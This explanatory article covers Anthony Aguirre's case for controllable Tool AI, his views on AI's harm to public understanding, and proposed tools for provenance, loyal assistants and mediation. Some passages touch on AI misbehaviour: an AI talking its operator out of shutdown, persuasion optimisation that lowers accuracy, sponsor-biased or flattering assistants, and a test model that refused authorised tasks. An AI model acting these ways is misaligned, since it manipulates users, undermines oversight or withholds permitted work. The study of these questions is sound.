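# Anthony Aguirre on AI, shared understanding and tools for collective reasoning

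## Who Anthony Aguirre is and what he means by Tool AI

Anthony Aguirre is a theoretical physicist at the University of California, Santa Cruz, who has spent much of the past decade on the social effects of artificial intelligence. He co-founded the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that works on the risks of powerful technologies, and Metaculus, a website that collects and combines its users' forecasts. FLI's *Our people* page lists him as president and chief executive. He holds that AI is damaging the ways people work out together what is true, and that a different kind of AI, which he calls Tool AI, could repair some of the damage.

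### Career

Aguirre researches theoretical cosmology, gravitation and statistical mechanics, and holds a chair in the physics of information, according to *Anthony Aguirre*, his profile at the Future of Life Institute (FLI). He co-founded the Foundational Questions Institute, which supports research in fundamental physics, in 2006 and FLI in 2014, according to Silicon Flatirons' biography *Anthony Aguirre*. He founded both with the physicist Max Tegmark, who now chairs FLI.

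In a February 2025 interview with Daniel Filan, host of the AI safety podcast AXRP, Aguirre recalled that human-level AI looked decades away when FLI began, which made the subject "pleasantly abstract". FLI funded research on AI safety from 2015 and brought together academics, company staff and a few policymakers. Its open letter of early 2023, which called for a pause in AI development, changed the organisation's character. FLI had taken positions before, on nuclear and autonomous weapons, but none had conflicted so directly with the aims of the major AI companies. It now wants mandatory licences for the most advanced systems. An FLI press release by Hardin (2026), *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human*, quotes Aguirre calling the popular movement against the AI companies "an immune response" to a race to replace people. He therefore writes about AI and public understanding as both a scientist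 and a policy campaigner.

He is also involved in FLI's sister body, the Future of Life Foundation, which incubates new organisations by giving them seed money, finding their leaders and helping to run them in their early days. Aguirre told Filan that it was "just getting started", with a staff of two and one fully launched organisation, an AI policy group called CARMA. He named himself and a colleague, Josh Jacobson, as contacts for would-be founders, but gave no title for his own role.

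### Metaculus

Aguirre started Metaculus at about the same time as FLI, partly to help FLI. The EA Forum dates its founding to November 2015 and lists Greg Laughlin and Max Wainwright as his co-founders; Silicon Flatirons gives the year as 2014. Aguirre told Filan that anyone who hopes to steer the future needs some idea of what may happen and how different actions would change it. He also wanted a way to find out who predicts well.

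Questions on Metaculus have definite answers. Each has resolution criteria, which are rules fixed in advance for deciding what counts as a yes. For instance, a question about whether the United States and China will be at war before 2035 has to define what counts as a war. Users enter their own probabilities, give their reasons in the comments and revise their forecasts as news arrives. Metaculus combines the forecasts into a single figure, the Community Prediction, which takes into account when people made them. Once the outcome is known, the site scores each forecaster.

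Metaculus' *Less Noise, More Truth* describes the scoring as an incentive for people to enter what they really believe. The logarithmic score, a textbook example of such a rule, shows how this is possible. Suppose a forecaster believes an event is 70% likely and reports a probability *q*. The score is ln *q* if the event happens and ln(1 − *q*) if it doesn't, so the forecaster expects to earn

0.7 ln *q* + 0.3 ln(1 − *q*).

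This expression is highest when *q* is 0.7, where it is about −0.61. Reporting 0.9 to sound confident lowers the expected score to about −0.76.

On prediction markets such as Kalshi and Polymarket, traders buy shares that pay out if an event happens, and the price of a share serves as the forecast. Metaculus forecasters don't buy shares or stake anything. They compete for places on accuracy leaderboards, medals and tournament prizes, and many take part for the pleasure of being right. A rich user therefore can't move the forecast by spending more, but someone with private knowledge has less to gain by revealing it than a trader would. Aguirre has since found Metaculus forecasts less useful to FLI than he had hoped.

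### The argument of *Keep the Future Human*

Aguirre set out his position on AI at length in *Keep the Future Human*, an essay dated 5 March 2025. It argues that governments should stop companies from building AI that is at once highly capable, general and autonomous, and that the effort should go into tools that people control. He calls this closing the "gates". Governments would measure and cap the computing power that goes into AI, impose strict liability on developers who combine the three properties, and regulate other systems according to their risk. He thinks that nobody could control a system that exceeded human ability on all three counts, so no human would win a race to build one. He accepts that humanity might one day choose to build such systems, but only by a deliberate decision and once it knows how to do so safely.

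In the essay's ninth chapter, *Engineering the future*, Aguirre accepts that this approach would delay cures for disease, and he calls the delay "a real cost". He argues that doctors and scientists with good tools could still get most of the benefit. He points to AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, which used about one hundred-thousandth of the computation that went into the language model GPT-4. He adds that people can wait for a safe version of the more powerful technology and "almost everyone" will still share in the rewards. The exceptions are people who would die before then. Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on how likely disaster is and on how much the tools can do without their more powerful successors.

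He has held this position since. In May 2026 he discussed a newer series of essays, *A Better Path for AI*, on the Future of Life Institute Podcast episode *Why We Should Build AI Tools, Not AI Replacements*. In the episode, he argued for purpose-built tools and against races for attention, emotional attachment, automation and superintelligence.

### What counts as AGI, and what counts as a tool

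Aguirre uses AGI to mean Autonomous-General-Intelligence, rather than the usual "artificial general intelligence." Autonomy is independence of action, generality is breadth of scope and the ability to adapt to new tasks, and intelligence is competence at cognitive work, or capability. Full AGI has all three at or above the level of top human experts, a standard that no single person meets. Superintelligence exceeds that standard. Aguirre finds the common description of AGI as "human-level" AI unhelpful because people differ so much at any given task that there is no single human level, and because an AI system may be far better than people at arithmetic and much worse at something else.

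Aguirre's wording makes autonomy part of the definition of AGI. A system that could answer any question as well as the best expert but never acted on its answers might count as AGI in ordinary usage, but it doesn't in Aguirre's.

Tool AI is AI that remains a tool that people can control because at least one of the three properties is weak or missing. Aguirre gives examples of the possible combinations.

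| System | Capability | Generality | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go | High | Low | Low |
| A bot that bids in auctions | Low | Low | High |
| A small language model | Low | High | Low |
| A passive "oracle" that only answers questions | High | High | Low |
| Full AGI, for comparison | High | High | High |

AlphaGo, the bidding bot and the small language model are each strong in one property, and Keep the Future Human counts them among the least problematic kinds of AI. Aguirre expects systems that combine two, like the oracle, to have wider uses and greater risks, and to need major efforts to manage. A tool can still do harm. Aguirre contrasts a chainsaw, which is dangerous but not *inherently* unsafe, with a pet tiger.

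The "high" and "low" entries are points on a scale. Aguirre describes a spectrum from passive systems, which supply information and leave the action to the user, to agents that act with little oversight. An oracle can become an agent without any change to the model inside it if somebody connects it to an email account and lets it carry out its own advice. Aguirre concedes in a footnote that it may be hard to build a very general and capable system that nobody can easily make autonomous. Generality is also hard to judge. Driving a car looks like a narrow task, he notes, but doing it safely takes a wide knowledge of the world.

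Aguirre also wants tools that can do large jobs, so he proposes composite systems, in which engineers would join several AI components with ordinary software so that people could follow what the parts were doing. Some components might be opaque, but none would come close to AGI by itself; only the whole system would be both general and highly capable. Keep the Future Human credits earlier versions of the idea to Eric Drexler's "Comprehensive AI Services" and to the "Open Agency Architecture" of David Dalrymple and others. One drawback is that AI components could exchange information more efficiently in forms that people can't read. Another is that a modular system may take more engineering than one enormous network. Aguirre would put human understanding first, and he expects limits on computing power to make the modular approach the practical one. His more ambitious tools therefore depend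 partly on the same caps that he wants for stopping AGI.

### Meaningful human control

An AI needs more than a missing property to count as a tool. In a table of AI types, Aguirre also lists "guaranteed control" as an ingredient of Tool AI, and elsewhere in the essay he says the control must be in proportion to the capability. He asks for *meaningful human control*, which has two parts.

One part concerns design, and requires that people be closely involved in what the system is doing and make the key decisions themselves. When he wrote the essay, Aguirre thought that most AI systems met this condition. He also reported that companies were shifting their efforts toward general-purpose agents that users could hand real work to, so he did not expect most systems to keep meeting it.

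The other part applies to whatever autonomy a system does have. Its developer must provide guarantees that limit what it can do. Keep the Future Human strictly defines a guarantee as the probability that some event will happen, together with a reason to believe that number. If an AI assistant can send messages, a promise that it rarely sends one without permission doesn't qualify, because it gives no probability. A promise of fewer than one unauthorised message in a million tasks does, but it still needs a reason to believe it, which could come from the software's design or from extensive tests. Aguirre borrows this standard from other fields where failure kills people. Engineers in those fields calculate figures such as the mean time between failures and publish them in a safety case, a documented argument that a system is safe enough for its purpose.

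Aguirre uses simple arithmetic to show why a loose assurance isn't enough for a system that acts by itself. If each step of a 20-step task goes right 97% of the time, the whole task goes right only about half the time (0.97^20 ≈ 0.54).

Mathematical proof would be the best reason to believe a guarantee. Aguirre draws on research by Steve Omohundro, Tegmark, Yoshua Bengio, Dalrymple and others that aims to write programs with a stated property, such as that a human can shut them down, and then prove formally that the property holds. Keep the Future Human describes this as feasible in 2025 for quite short programs and simple properties. Aguirre expected AI-powered proof software to extend it to much more complex programs, including the "wrappers" that surround an AI model, and perhaps to AI itself. Even then, a proof would cover only the stated property, so proving that the off-switch works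 wouldn't rule out an AI system persuading its operator not to press it.

By Aguirre's own account, ordinary AI models are far from meeting this standard. A chess program may make moves that nobody foresaw, but it will only ever play chess. Aguirre writes that general-purpose AI can be unpredictable in its range of tasks, its kind of behaviour and its actual outputs, and that, given how developers now build these systems, this is so "in practice and even in principle". If he is right, a developer would struggle to give a well-founded number for any general agent built this way, and would have to rely mostly on human decision-making. Narrower tools could meet the standard more easily. For a system that helps people check facts, the figure to ask for would be an error rate backed by tests.

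### Where shared understanding comes in

Most of Keep the Future Human is about AGI. Aguirre discusses shared understanding late in the essay, when he considers how a society could govern the AI it does build. He finds present governments slow, often captured by special interests and less and less trusted. But he traces much of the weakness to "degraded social institutions" outside formal government, by which he means the systems people use to develop a shared understanding, coordinate and hold a meaningful debate. Part of this is called epistemics, the ways a person or a society forms, checks and shares beliefs. He thinks AI has so far made the damage worse, but that AI tools could help undo it.

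He states this diagnosis in a few sentences and doesn't try to measure it. Cause and effect could also run the other way, since a government that keeps failing will lose the public's trust however good the public debate is. Special interests, which he also mentions, can capture a regulator even in a well-informed country.

Someone could reject everything Aguirre says about AGI and still want better ways to check claims, but Aguirre's own plan for closing the gates would be hard to carry out without them. He names political and social will as the plan's key missing ingredient, and he expects it to come from a widespread realisation of what AI companies are doing. A public that can't agree on the facts will have trouble reaching that realisation. He doubts that market incentives will produce tools for better public discussion, but he lists some existing efforts to build on. One is his own Metaculus,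 which he includes because forecasts tie an argument to predictions that events can prove wrong.

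## Why Aguirre thinks AI is damaging shared understanding

Aguirre explained the reasoning behind his diagnosis in a July 2025 podcast interview with Spencer Greenberg, Clearer Thinking's *AI* (2025). He said his biggest fear about AI is "the present trajectory", in which companies and governments already push hard to increase simple measures such as attention, revenue, user numbers and GDP growth, and AI helps them push harder. He ranked a rogue AI that rapidly improves itself second. His main fear therefore doesn't depend on anyone building AGI, since even the narrow program that ranks posts in a social media feed could help bring it about.

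### The optimisation argument

Aguirre pictures every way the world could be as a point in a space with an enormous number of dimensions, one for each thing that can vary. Only a tiny region of that space is good for people. As a made-up example, suppose a good society has to keep 20 things within bounds, such as air quality, household income and the accuracy of the news, and half of the possible range for each is acceptable. If the 20 vary independently, only about one in a million combinations (0.5^20) is acceptable.

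An optimiser moves the world in whatever direction raises one chosen measure, *x*. Nothing holds other quantities in place, so a hard enough push will almost inevitably carry the world out of the region of good outcomes. Rules against particular harms help only for a while. Aguirre says that if north is the best direction for *x* but leads to famine, people can block the way north, and the optimiser will go northeast. A more capable optimiser finds more ways around the rules. Adding a second goal, *y*, protects *y* but leaves some forgotten *z* unprotected. In Greenberg's framing, anyone who optimises *x* without limit is willing to give up any amount of everything else for a little more *x*.

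Even if the good region is small, a small step may not leave it, and a society with too little of *x* gains by getting more. The argument also requires that the optimiser push hard and be indifferent to everything else. Whether real companies behave this way depends on law, competition and customers. A newspaper that wants more readers, for example, also has to worry about libel suits and losing subscribers when it gets things wrong. Aguirre's answer is that AI will drive these changes faster than people and institutions can respond.

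Social media is Aguirre's main example of optimisation that has already gone too far. Companies tuned their platforms to hold attention, a practice known as engagement optimisation, which he blames for polarised debate, addicted users and a public that can't tell what is true. He says most people now get their beliefs from influencers and media outlets that are rewarded with shares and likes, which have little to do with accuracy. He fears that AI systems "optimized for engagement" would be even more addictive and manipulative.

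### Goodhart's law and Aguirre's broader version

Greenberg connected the argument to Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure stops being good once people make it a target. Aguirre gave the example of a university that wants to hire good scientists and counts papers and citations to find them. Scientists respond by writing more papers and citing themselves, and the counts become a worse and worse measure of who is good.

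Aguirre calls his version "slightly broader" because it doesn't require the measure to fail. An optimiser can fully achieve its goal and still wreck things it never measured. Social media illustrates both versions. A reader who takes a post's share count as a sign that it is true is relying on a measure that is no longer reliable, as in Goodhart's law. But for a company that sells advertising, attention is close to the real goal, and the company gets plenty of it while other people bear the damage to public debate. The company therefore has little reason to want a measure that would serve the reader better.

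Developers train chatbots partly by reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training makes the highly rated kinds more likely. Despite his criticisms, Aguirre thinks this has worked well so far, because the ratings reflect many complicated preferences at once and so discourage rudeness, flattery, unhelpfulness and error. He expects the method to fail for much more powerful systems. His complaint about the chatbots of 2025 therefore mostly concerns what companies may tune them for next.

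### How AI could do the damage

Keep the Future Human describes several ways AI could harm public understanding, not all of which involve making people believe false things.

One reason is the volume of AI-generated content. Aguirre writes that AI has already flooded information channels with it, steered people towards the most divisive material and made truth harder to tell from fiction. Generated content can do damage without persuading anyone, by making reliable information harder to find.

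Machines that impersonate people are a separate problem. They make scams and phishing more effective, and Aguirre expects them to disrupt public debate and political choice if enough of them take part. Tech Policy Press' *The AI Election Panic* describes a small case from the 2024 US election campaign, in which an AI imitation of President Biden's voice called up to 20,000 New Hampshire voters and discouraged them from voting.

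Aguirre is also concerned about addictive feeds. AI already selects what appears in them, and he expects it to start generating the content too, "customized to be compulsively consumed by a single person". The system would use that person's reactions to shape the next item. Such a system is designed to increase the time people spend on it, so any false beliefs it caused would be a side effect.

The last mechanism is people doing more of their online business through technology companies' AI assistants, which Aguirre thinks will probably replace search engines and feeds as the place where companies persuade customers and make money from them. A page of search results at least shows competing sources side by side, but an assistant can give one answer, and the user may never learn what it left out. Aguirre therefore wants assistants that are loyal to their users.

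The notes to the Future of Life Institute Podcast episode on Aguirre's *A Better Path for AI* essays link the races for attention and emotional attachment with concentrated power and a loss of human agency. Emotional attachment could also affect what people believe, since they tend to give weight to what a trusted companion tells them.

### The case that the alarm is overstated

Simon and Altay (2025) argue in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, a paper for the Knight First Amendment Institute, that commentators have overestimated generative AI's effect on elections. They first point out that large numbers of people are hard to persuade by any means. They cite Kalla and Broockman's 2017 analysis of 40 field experiments, which estimated that campaign contact and advertising had an average effect of zero on Americans' choice of candidate in general elections. In a later experiment, a campaign showed about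 1.7 million persuadable voters an average of 754 adverts each over eight months. This had minimal effect, so using AI to write slightly better adverts would only improve a method that barely works.

They find the flooding argument weak because attention is scarce. A false story has no effect until somebody reads it, and the people who read a lot of misinformation mostly go looking for it. People who dislike vaccines, for instance, are much more likely to visit vaccine-sceptical websites. The internet already had more than enough false content for them before generative AI arrived, so there is little unmet demand for more.

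Simon and Altay also doubt that better fakes will matter much. Propagandists can already mislead people with old photographs and false captions, and people judge a video largely by who shares it. A poor-quality phone video from the BBC will have more impact than a polished one from an ordinary social media user. Personalised messages need detailed, up-to-date data, cost money to deliver and can annoy the people who receive them.

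The 2024 elections gave this view some support. According to Tech Policy Press, the Alan Turing Institute found no significant evidence that AI had altered results. Brookings' *When it comes to understanding AI's impact on elections* criticises the alarm before the US vote for resting on very little evidence, but adds that researchers still know little about the effects. Linzer and Harper (2025), in *Countdown to the Midterms*, agree that the catastrophe some people feared did not happen, but warn against mistaking that for stability.

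Aguirre could accept all of this about election results and still think AI is damaging shared understanding, because a vote can come out the same way even if citizens no longer agree on basic facts. Simon and Altay consider this possibility and reply that most people rely on a few trusted sources, which would lose their audience if competitors caught them using AI to mislead. They cite surveys in which people still turn to mainstream outlets, and point to HugoDécrypte, France's largest news influencer, as a newcomer that now offers high-quality coverage. Aguirre has a much lower opinion of the sources people use, and this disagreement matters more to the dispute than the quality of AI fakes.

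Simon and Altay cite a meta-analysis covering 40 countries and more than 194,000 participants, which found that people are good at spotting false news but too sceptical of true news. They use it to show that people aren't gullible, but it also supports Aguirre's case. Fakes that convince nobody could still harm a public that leans towards disbelief, if they give people another reason to doubt genuine reports.

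Chatbots can also correct false beliefs. Simon and Altay describe a 2024 study by Costello and colleagues in which discussions with a language model reduced people's belief in false conspiracy theories but not in true ones, such as the CIA's covert MK Ultra programme. In other experiments, talking with a model made people less worried about HPV vaccination and more favourable to action on climate change. Simon and Altay suggest that models may persuade best when the evidence supports their claims. They add that researchers paid the participants to talk, and that conspiracy theorists may come to avoid chatbots as they now avoid Wikipedia. Even so, these results suggest that assistants won't inevitably make public understanding worse, and Aguirre himself thinks people could build AI that improves it.

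### What the persuasion experiments found

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments that tested AI assistants as a means of persuasion, with 76,977 UK adults between December 2024 and May 2025. Participants rated their agreement with a political position on a 100-point scale, talked with one of 19 language models, then rated their agreement again. The researchers instructed each model to argue for a set position on one of 707 issues. They compared the final ratings with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

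The conversations lasted about nine minutes on average and moved opinion by 9.4 points in the average condition. Conversation is evidently more persuasive than text that people simply read. GPT-4.5 moved opinion 3.6 points more in conversation than through a 200-word message it had written, a gain of about half. When the team contacted participants in the first experiment a month later, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained.

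The experiments give less support to fears about personalised persuasion. The researchers gave some models the participant's first rating and written reasons for it, and trained others on further details such as age and party. Personalisation added only 0.43 points on average and never more than 1. That fits Simon and Altay's doubts about tailored political messages. The result is less relevant to the feeds Aguirre describes, which could learn from months of behaviour and would aim to keep a person watching. The comparison also doesn't measure the tailoring that happens in any conversation, because the models without personal data could still respond to what participants said.

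Models told to concentrate on facts and evidence moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. An AI fact-checker, which the researchers validated against professionals, rated 81% of all the claims as accurate. But the most persuasive models became less accurate when told to use facts. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate with that instruction and 78% with other instructions.

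Another part of the study comes close to directly testing Aguirre's optimisation argument. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a second model to predict how far a reply would change a person's mind. At each turn the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies, and the second model chose the one it scored as most persuasive. On open models, this selection raised persuasion by 2.3 points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points, although nobody had told the models to make false claims. The inaccurate claims don't seem to explain the gain in persuasion, because when the researchers told one model to use fabricated information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive.

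Aguirre's broader version of Goodhart's law predicts this pattern. The researchers optimized for one measure and increased it, while accuracy, which they hadn't included in the target, declined. The decline was small, and the target was persuasion rather than engagement. Accuracy fell further with the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions. The researchers estimated that these would move opinion by 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who had disagreed at the start, and that nearly 30% of the claims would be inaccurate, compared with 16% on average. The technique also works on a small model that can run on a laptop, raising its effect from about 6 points to 9, level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

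Hackenburg and colleagues chose a politically balanced set of issues, so their models moved people towards both left-wing and right-wing positions. Costello's results suggest that the truth sets some limit on what a chatbot can talk people into. That limit may be weaker for political opinions, because a model can find some facts to support almost any of them.

### From one conversation to a whole society

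It is hard to know how much these effects would shift public opinion outside an experiment. As a rough illustration, suppose a tenth of the public had one conversation of average strength, all on the same side of an issue. Average opinion would move by about 0.9 points, and that shift would shrink to under 0.4 points after a month if it faded as GPT-4o's did. Conversations arguing for the other side would cancel some of the shift, while repeated conversations might add to it. Hackenburg and colleagues think the main obstacle is that few people may choose to have long, fact-heavy political discussions with a chatbot without being paid.

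Aguirre argues that with assistants, people may not have to make that choice. Someone who already asks an assistant about everything else will sooner or later ask it about politics. In a 2024 survey that Simon and Altay cite, only 7% of people used generative AI for political news, but chatbots have far more users now. Simon and Altay note that no AI company had said it would let political parties send tailored messages through its assistant, and they think the law in many countries would prevent it. This is more reassuring about parties than about the companies, which could favour their own products and interests without selling access to anyone.

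Floods of content, impersonation and emotional attachment are even harder to test. A nine-minute conversation with a chatbot can't show how years with an AI companion would affect someone. Researchers can also experiment on real platforms. Simon and Altay describe an experiment that removed political adverts from users' Facebook and Instagram feeds for six weeks before the 2020 US election. It found no effect on political knowledge, polarisation or turnout, but it changed only the adverts. Experiments that compare one group of users with another could also miss the kind of harm Aguirre describes. If a platform makes public debate worse for everyone, both groups are affected and the comparison won't detect it.

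## The tools he proposes for checking claims and reasoning together

Aguirre describes most of his remedies only in outline. Keep the Future Human has a few paragraphs on tools for tracing claims to their sources, assistants that work for their users, and AI that helps large groups bargain and talk. Other people have written most of the detailed designs, and some have begun to build them.

### Tracing a claim to its source

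In the Clearer Thinking interview, Greenberg asked what good epistemic infrastructure would look like. Aguirre replied that a reader should be able to trace any statement to whoever is responsible for it, and then further back to its origin in a person's mind or in verified data about the world, such as a photograph. The record of these steps is the statement's provenance. He suggested registering the data on a blockchain "or something like that", meaning a shared record that nobody can change without others noticing.

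Suppose a newspaper reports that 20% of teenagers in a city sleep less than six hours a night. The story cites a charity's report, which takes the figure from a university dataset of sleep times recorded by wrist sensors on 2,000 teenagers. A reader who traces the figure back through these sources might find that the charity's figure covers only school nights and that the journalist left this out. Or the reader might find that each source is cited accurately but the sensors count lying awake as sleep.

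Cryptography can secure part of this trail. The university runs its dataset through a function that produces a short fingerprint of the file, then signs the fingerprint with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature with a matching public key, and the check fails if even one number in the file has changed since. A valid signature shows that the holder of the key signed this exact file. It can't show that the sensors worked, that the 2,000 teenagers were typical of the city or that the charity read the data correctly. Similarly, a photo signed by the camera that took it may show a staged scene.

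Each link in the trail also adds doubt. In the example, the trail runs from the story to the report, then to the dataset, the sensor records, and finally how long people really slept. If each of these four links is 95% likely to be sound, independently of the others, the chance that all four are sound is 0.95^4, or about 81%. (The claim could still be true if a link failed, so this isn't the probability that the claim is true.) A separate study with its own four links would help a great deal, since the chance that both trails contain a fault is only about 3%. Ten newspapers quoting the same charity would add nothing, and a provenance tool could be most useful for showing readers when several reports rely on the same source.

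Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, presents a much fuller design than Aguirre's in *Design Sketches* (2025). It thanks him, among many others, for his input. Software would break a document into individual claims, follow the citations behind each one, infer missing links, score the sources and look for circular citations. Forethought sees no obvious technical barrier, but warns that language models' errors could accumulate as one model's output becomes the next one's input. It also thinks the system makes most sense at a large scale, so its builders would get little useful feedback early on.

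It is much cheaper to check a claim once for everybody than to have each reader's software check it again. Forethought estimates that a related tool, which would flag misleading rhetoric as a person reads, would cost at least $1 and perhaps hundreds of dollars per hour of reading. An AI-written note on a single social media post would cost between one and ten cents, and thousands of readers could share it.

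The best-known effort that Aguirre cites is C2PA, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. Its standard attaches "content credentials", a signed record of what made a file and how people edited it, to photographs and videos. C2PA deals with files rather than claims, so it wouldn't show whether the charity had misread its data. Many websites also strip this kind of information from uploaded files, so the credentials may never reach the viewer. In October 2025 The Washington Post uploaded an AI-generated video with content credentials to eight social platforms. Only YouTube told viewers that the video wasn't real, and only in the description. Missing credentials prove little, because so many genuine pictures have none.

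If, as Simon and Altay argue, people judge a video mainly by who shares it, better labels may change few minds. But they also cite a finding that people are too sceptical of true news, and provenance could help with that by letting a newspaper show doubters where a genuine photograph came from. Aguirre's version would also identify the person responsible for each statement, which could endanger whistleblowers. A workable system would need to let someone vouch for a source without naming them, as journalists do now.

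### Assistants that work for the user

Few readers would follow such trails themselves, so Aguirre proposes that loyal AI assistants do it for them. The idea comes from *AI loyalty* (Aguirre, Dempsey and colleagues, 2020), which compares assistants with doctors and lawyers. These professionals have a fiduciary duty, meaning they must put their clients' interests first and handle conflicts of interest carefully. The paper argues that an AI assistant could be even more loyal than a person, because software presumably has no salary or pride to protect.

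Aguirre and colleagues want designers to remove clear conflicts of interest, such as recommendations that earn money for the assistant's maker, and to tell users prominently about any that remain. They also want users or auditors to be able to inspect the system's goals. They argue that disclosure alone isn't enough, because companies will bury the notices in their terms of use or show so many that people ignore them. *Designing Loyalty* (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026) gives an example where even disclosure is missing. Alexa for Shopping uses a customer's full shopping history to recommend products, but Amazon doesn't tell customers how the agent weighs Amazon's own products against the alternatives.

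An assistant's loyalty to its user can conflict with other people's interests. *AI loyalty* discusses an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which a man accidentally schedules dinner with his wife and dinner with the secretary-general for the same evening, so his assistant delays the secretary-general's plane. Aguirre and colleagues reply that a truly loyal assistant would share its user's concern for others, within some hard ethical limits. They concede that this doesn't help when users have no such concern.

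A similar problem arises in checking facts. An assistant that learns what its user likes may learn that he enjoys hearing that his opponents are lying. To serve his interests rather than his tastes, it would sometimes have to tell him that they are right. An assistant could fail to do this even if it were free of all commercial influence.

The law doesn't yet settle whether anyone owes users this loyalty. Greenwood (2026), in *Loyal Agent Evals*, surveyed the consumer terms of Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok in April 2026 and found that none accepted a duty of loyalty. He argues that where the terms create no agency relationship, fiduciary duties don't arise by default, so companies should promise specific behaviour by contract. Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, instead places the duty on the developer, who controls how the assistant behaves and can change it at any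 time. He argues that a company that designs an assistant to seem devoted to its user has already undertaken to act for that user, even if it denies this in its terms. If courts accepted this, companies couldn't escape the duty by rewriting their terms.

### Paying for loyalty and checking it

*AI loyalty* recommends business models in which the company's income depends on people using the assistant, not on what it does for them. This would allow a subscription, or including the assistant in the price of a phone, but not a commission on every hotel it recommends. Aguirre and colleagues worry that loyal assistants might then go mainly to people who can afford them. *Keep the Future Human* asks for assistants available to everyone, through public, non-profit or certified commercial providers.

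Some of the large companies have turned to advertising. According to *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026), ads may appear below ChatGPT's answers for eligible users of its Free and Go plans. The paper describes a cautious pattern of clearly labelled ads and identifies no publicly documented system that runs an open auction for sponsored content inside the answers. The pressure to advertise may grow. *Monetizing Intelligence* (2026) models a monopolist that chooses its assistant's quality, advertising and price together. Advertising makes the assistant less valuable to users, but the capability that makes it useful can also make the ads more valuable, so building a better assistant doesn't remove the incentive to advertise.

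A subscription doesn't remove every conflict either. A company that depends on subscriptions wants people to renew, and flattery may help. The rule in *AI loyalty* deals with kickbacks better than with flattery. Lange argues that developers face a conflict of loyalty wherever they let engagement, retention or satisfaction figures shape an assistant's training.

Users can sometimes counter bias in a model's recommendations themselves. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) tested sponsored recommendations in twelve language models and found that a user prompt of about thirty tokens (word fragments) removed the bias in all of them, except when the sponsored products were harmful. Users also have to suspect a bias before they will try to counter it.

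Checking loyalty from outside is harder. Lange points out that users can't see an assistant's training data or its developer's internal tests. Goodman (2026) calls verification "a very hard technical problem" in *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation*. An assistant has to infer what its user wants, and an honest mistake can look like favouritism. If it picks a more expensive hotel that belongs to its developer's partner, it may have been serving the partner, or it may have concluded from past bookings that the user cares about quiet rooms.

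Greenwood also built a test for a Stanford project on loyal agents. He gave GPT-4o mini, an older and smaller OpenAI model, a contract that spelled out its duties, and put it through 40 consumer scenarios. An AI judge passed its behaviour in 33 of them. In some of the failures, the model was too cautious and refused tasks the user had authorised. Conflicts of interest matter most to Aguirre, but only two scenarios contained the signals needed to test for them. The model passed both, which is very little evidence. The test also covered only a model that had been told to be loyal, so it doesn't address the worry that companies will give models other instructions.

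The "flip test" in Forethought's *Design Sketches* addresses the problem more directly. An evaluator asks an assistant the same question twice, changing only the name of the company involved. If the answers consistently favour the assistant's maker, the assistant is biased. Outsiders can run the test without access to the model's internals, although a developer who knows the questions could train the model to pass.

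A bill in Congress, the AI AGENT Act, would provide for outside checks on AI agents. Agents would owe their users a duty of loyalty, with restrictions on making money from users' data, according to a summary from the Office of Senator Mark Warner (2026). Warner released a draft in June 2026 and introduced the bill on 21 July, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). Under the draft, providers would register their agents with the Federal Trade Commission, and independent bodies could certify them. Certification would count in a provider's favour in court unless someone produced evidence against it. Goodman doubts that the commission is still independent enough for this, now that the Supreme Court has let the president fire commissioners. She also notes that the bill is about commerce, which leaves platforms free to promote some communications over others. The bill might well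 not cover an assistant that gave its user a slanted account of the news.

### Coordination and large-scale discussion

Aguirre also wants AI to help with coordination problems, in which everyone ends up worse off because anyone who acts first would lose by it. He gives antibiotic resistance as an example. Suppose that each of ten farms gains 3 by using antibiotics freely, but each farm that does so also lowers the payoff of all ten, itself included, by 1 through resistant bacteria. Whatever the others do, a farm gains a net 2 by using the drugs. If all ten use them, each ends up with 3 − 10 = −7, whereas each would have 0 if none did.

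Keep the Future Human suggests that AI could model such incentives, find a way out and help with the commitments. One way out is a pledge that takes effect only if all ten farms sign. A farm that refused would then be left at −7, so signing is the better choice. But a farm that signs can still gain 2 by cheating, so somebody has to catch cheaters. People have long known about this structure but usually lack enforcement. AI would help most where the interests are too complex for people to see a possible deal, or where it makes cheating easier to detect.

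His most striking idea is to let people "talk to a city" by conversing with an AI system that draws on the views and needs of millions of residents. He cites a pilot project, which is almost certainly Talk to the City, a tool from the non-profit AI Objectives Institute. It uses language models to sort large numbers of comments into themes, and readers can trace each theme back to the original comments. This matters because a fluent summary can make a divided city sound united or leave out a minority entirely. The system would also reflect only the views of people who took part.

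Aguirre also proposes using AI as a "credibly neutral" mediator, and says that current AI is "totally capable" of this. The best-known test is a 2024 study in *Science* by Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind, who called their system the Habermas Machine. People in small British groups each wrote down their opinion on a political question. The system drafted statements that the group might endorse, predicted how each member would rank them and put forward the likely winner. The members criticised that statement, and the system revised it. The experiments involved 5,734 people. Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and the groups were less divided afterwards.

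This supports Aguirre's view that AI is capable of mediating, and today's models are far stronger. It is weaker evidence that people would trust an AI mediator. The participants were discussing questions for a study, with no money or land at stake, and had little reason to suspect the mediator of taking sides. A couple dividing their property might feel differently if the mediator came from the same company as one partner's loyal assistant. A mediator also can't be loyal the way an assistant is, because it has to serve people who want different things.

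Community Notes on X build neutrality into the approval process instead. Readers propose a note that adds context to a post, and it appears only if people across the political spectrum find it helpful. The drawback is that an accurate note won't appear if one side dislikes it. *Will We Get Wise Enough Fast Enough?*, an October 2025 talk by the chief executive of Elicit, an AI research-tool company, reports that the first AI-written note had been approved. People vote on AI notes just as they do on any others. AI notes can appear sooner than notes that people write, perhaps before a false story has spread.

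### Whether markets will build them

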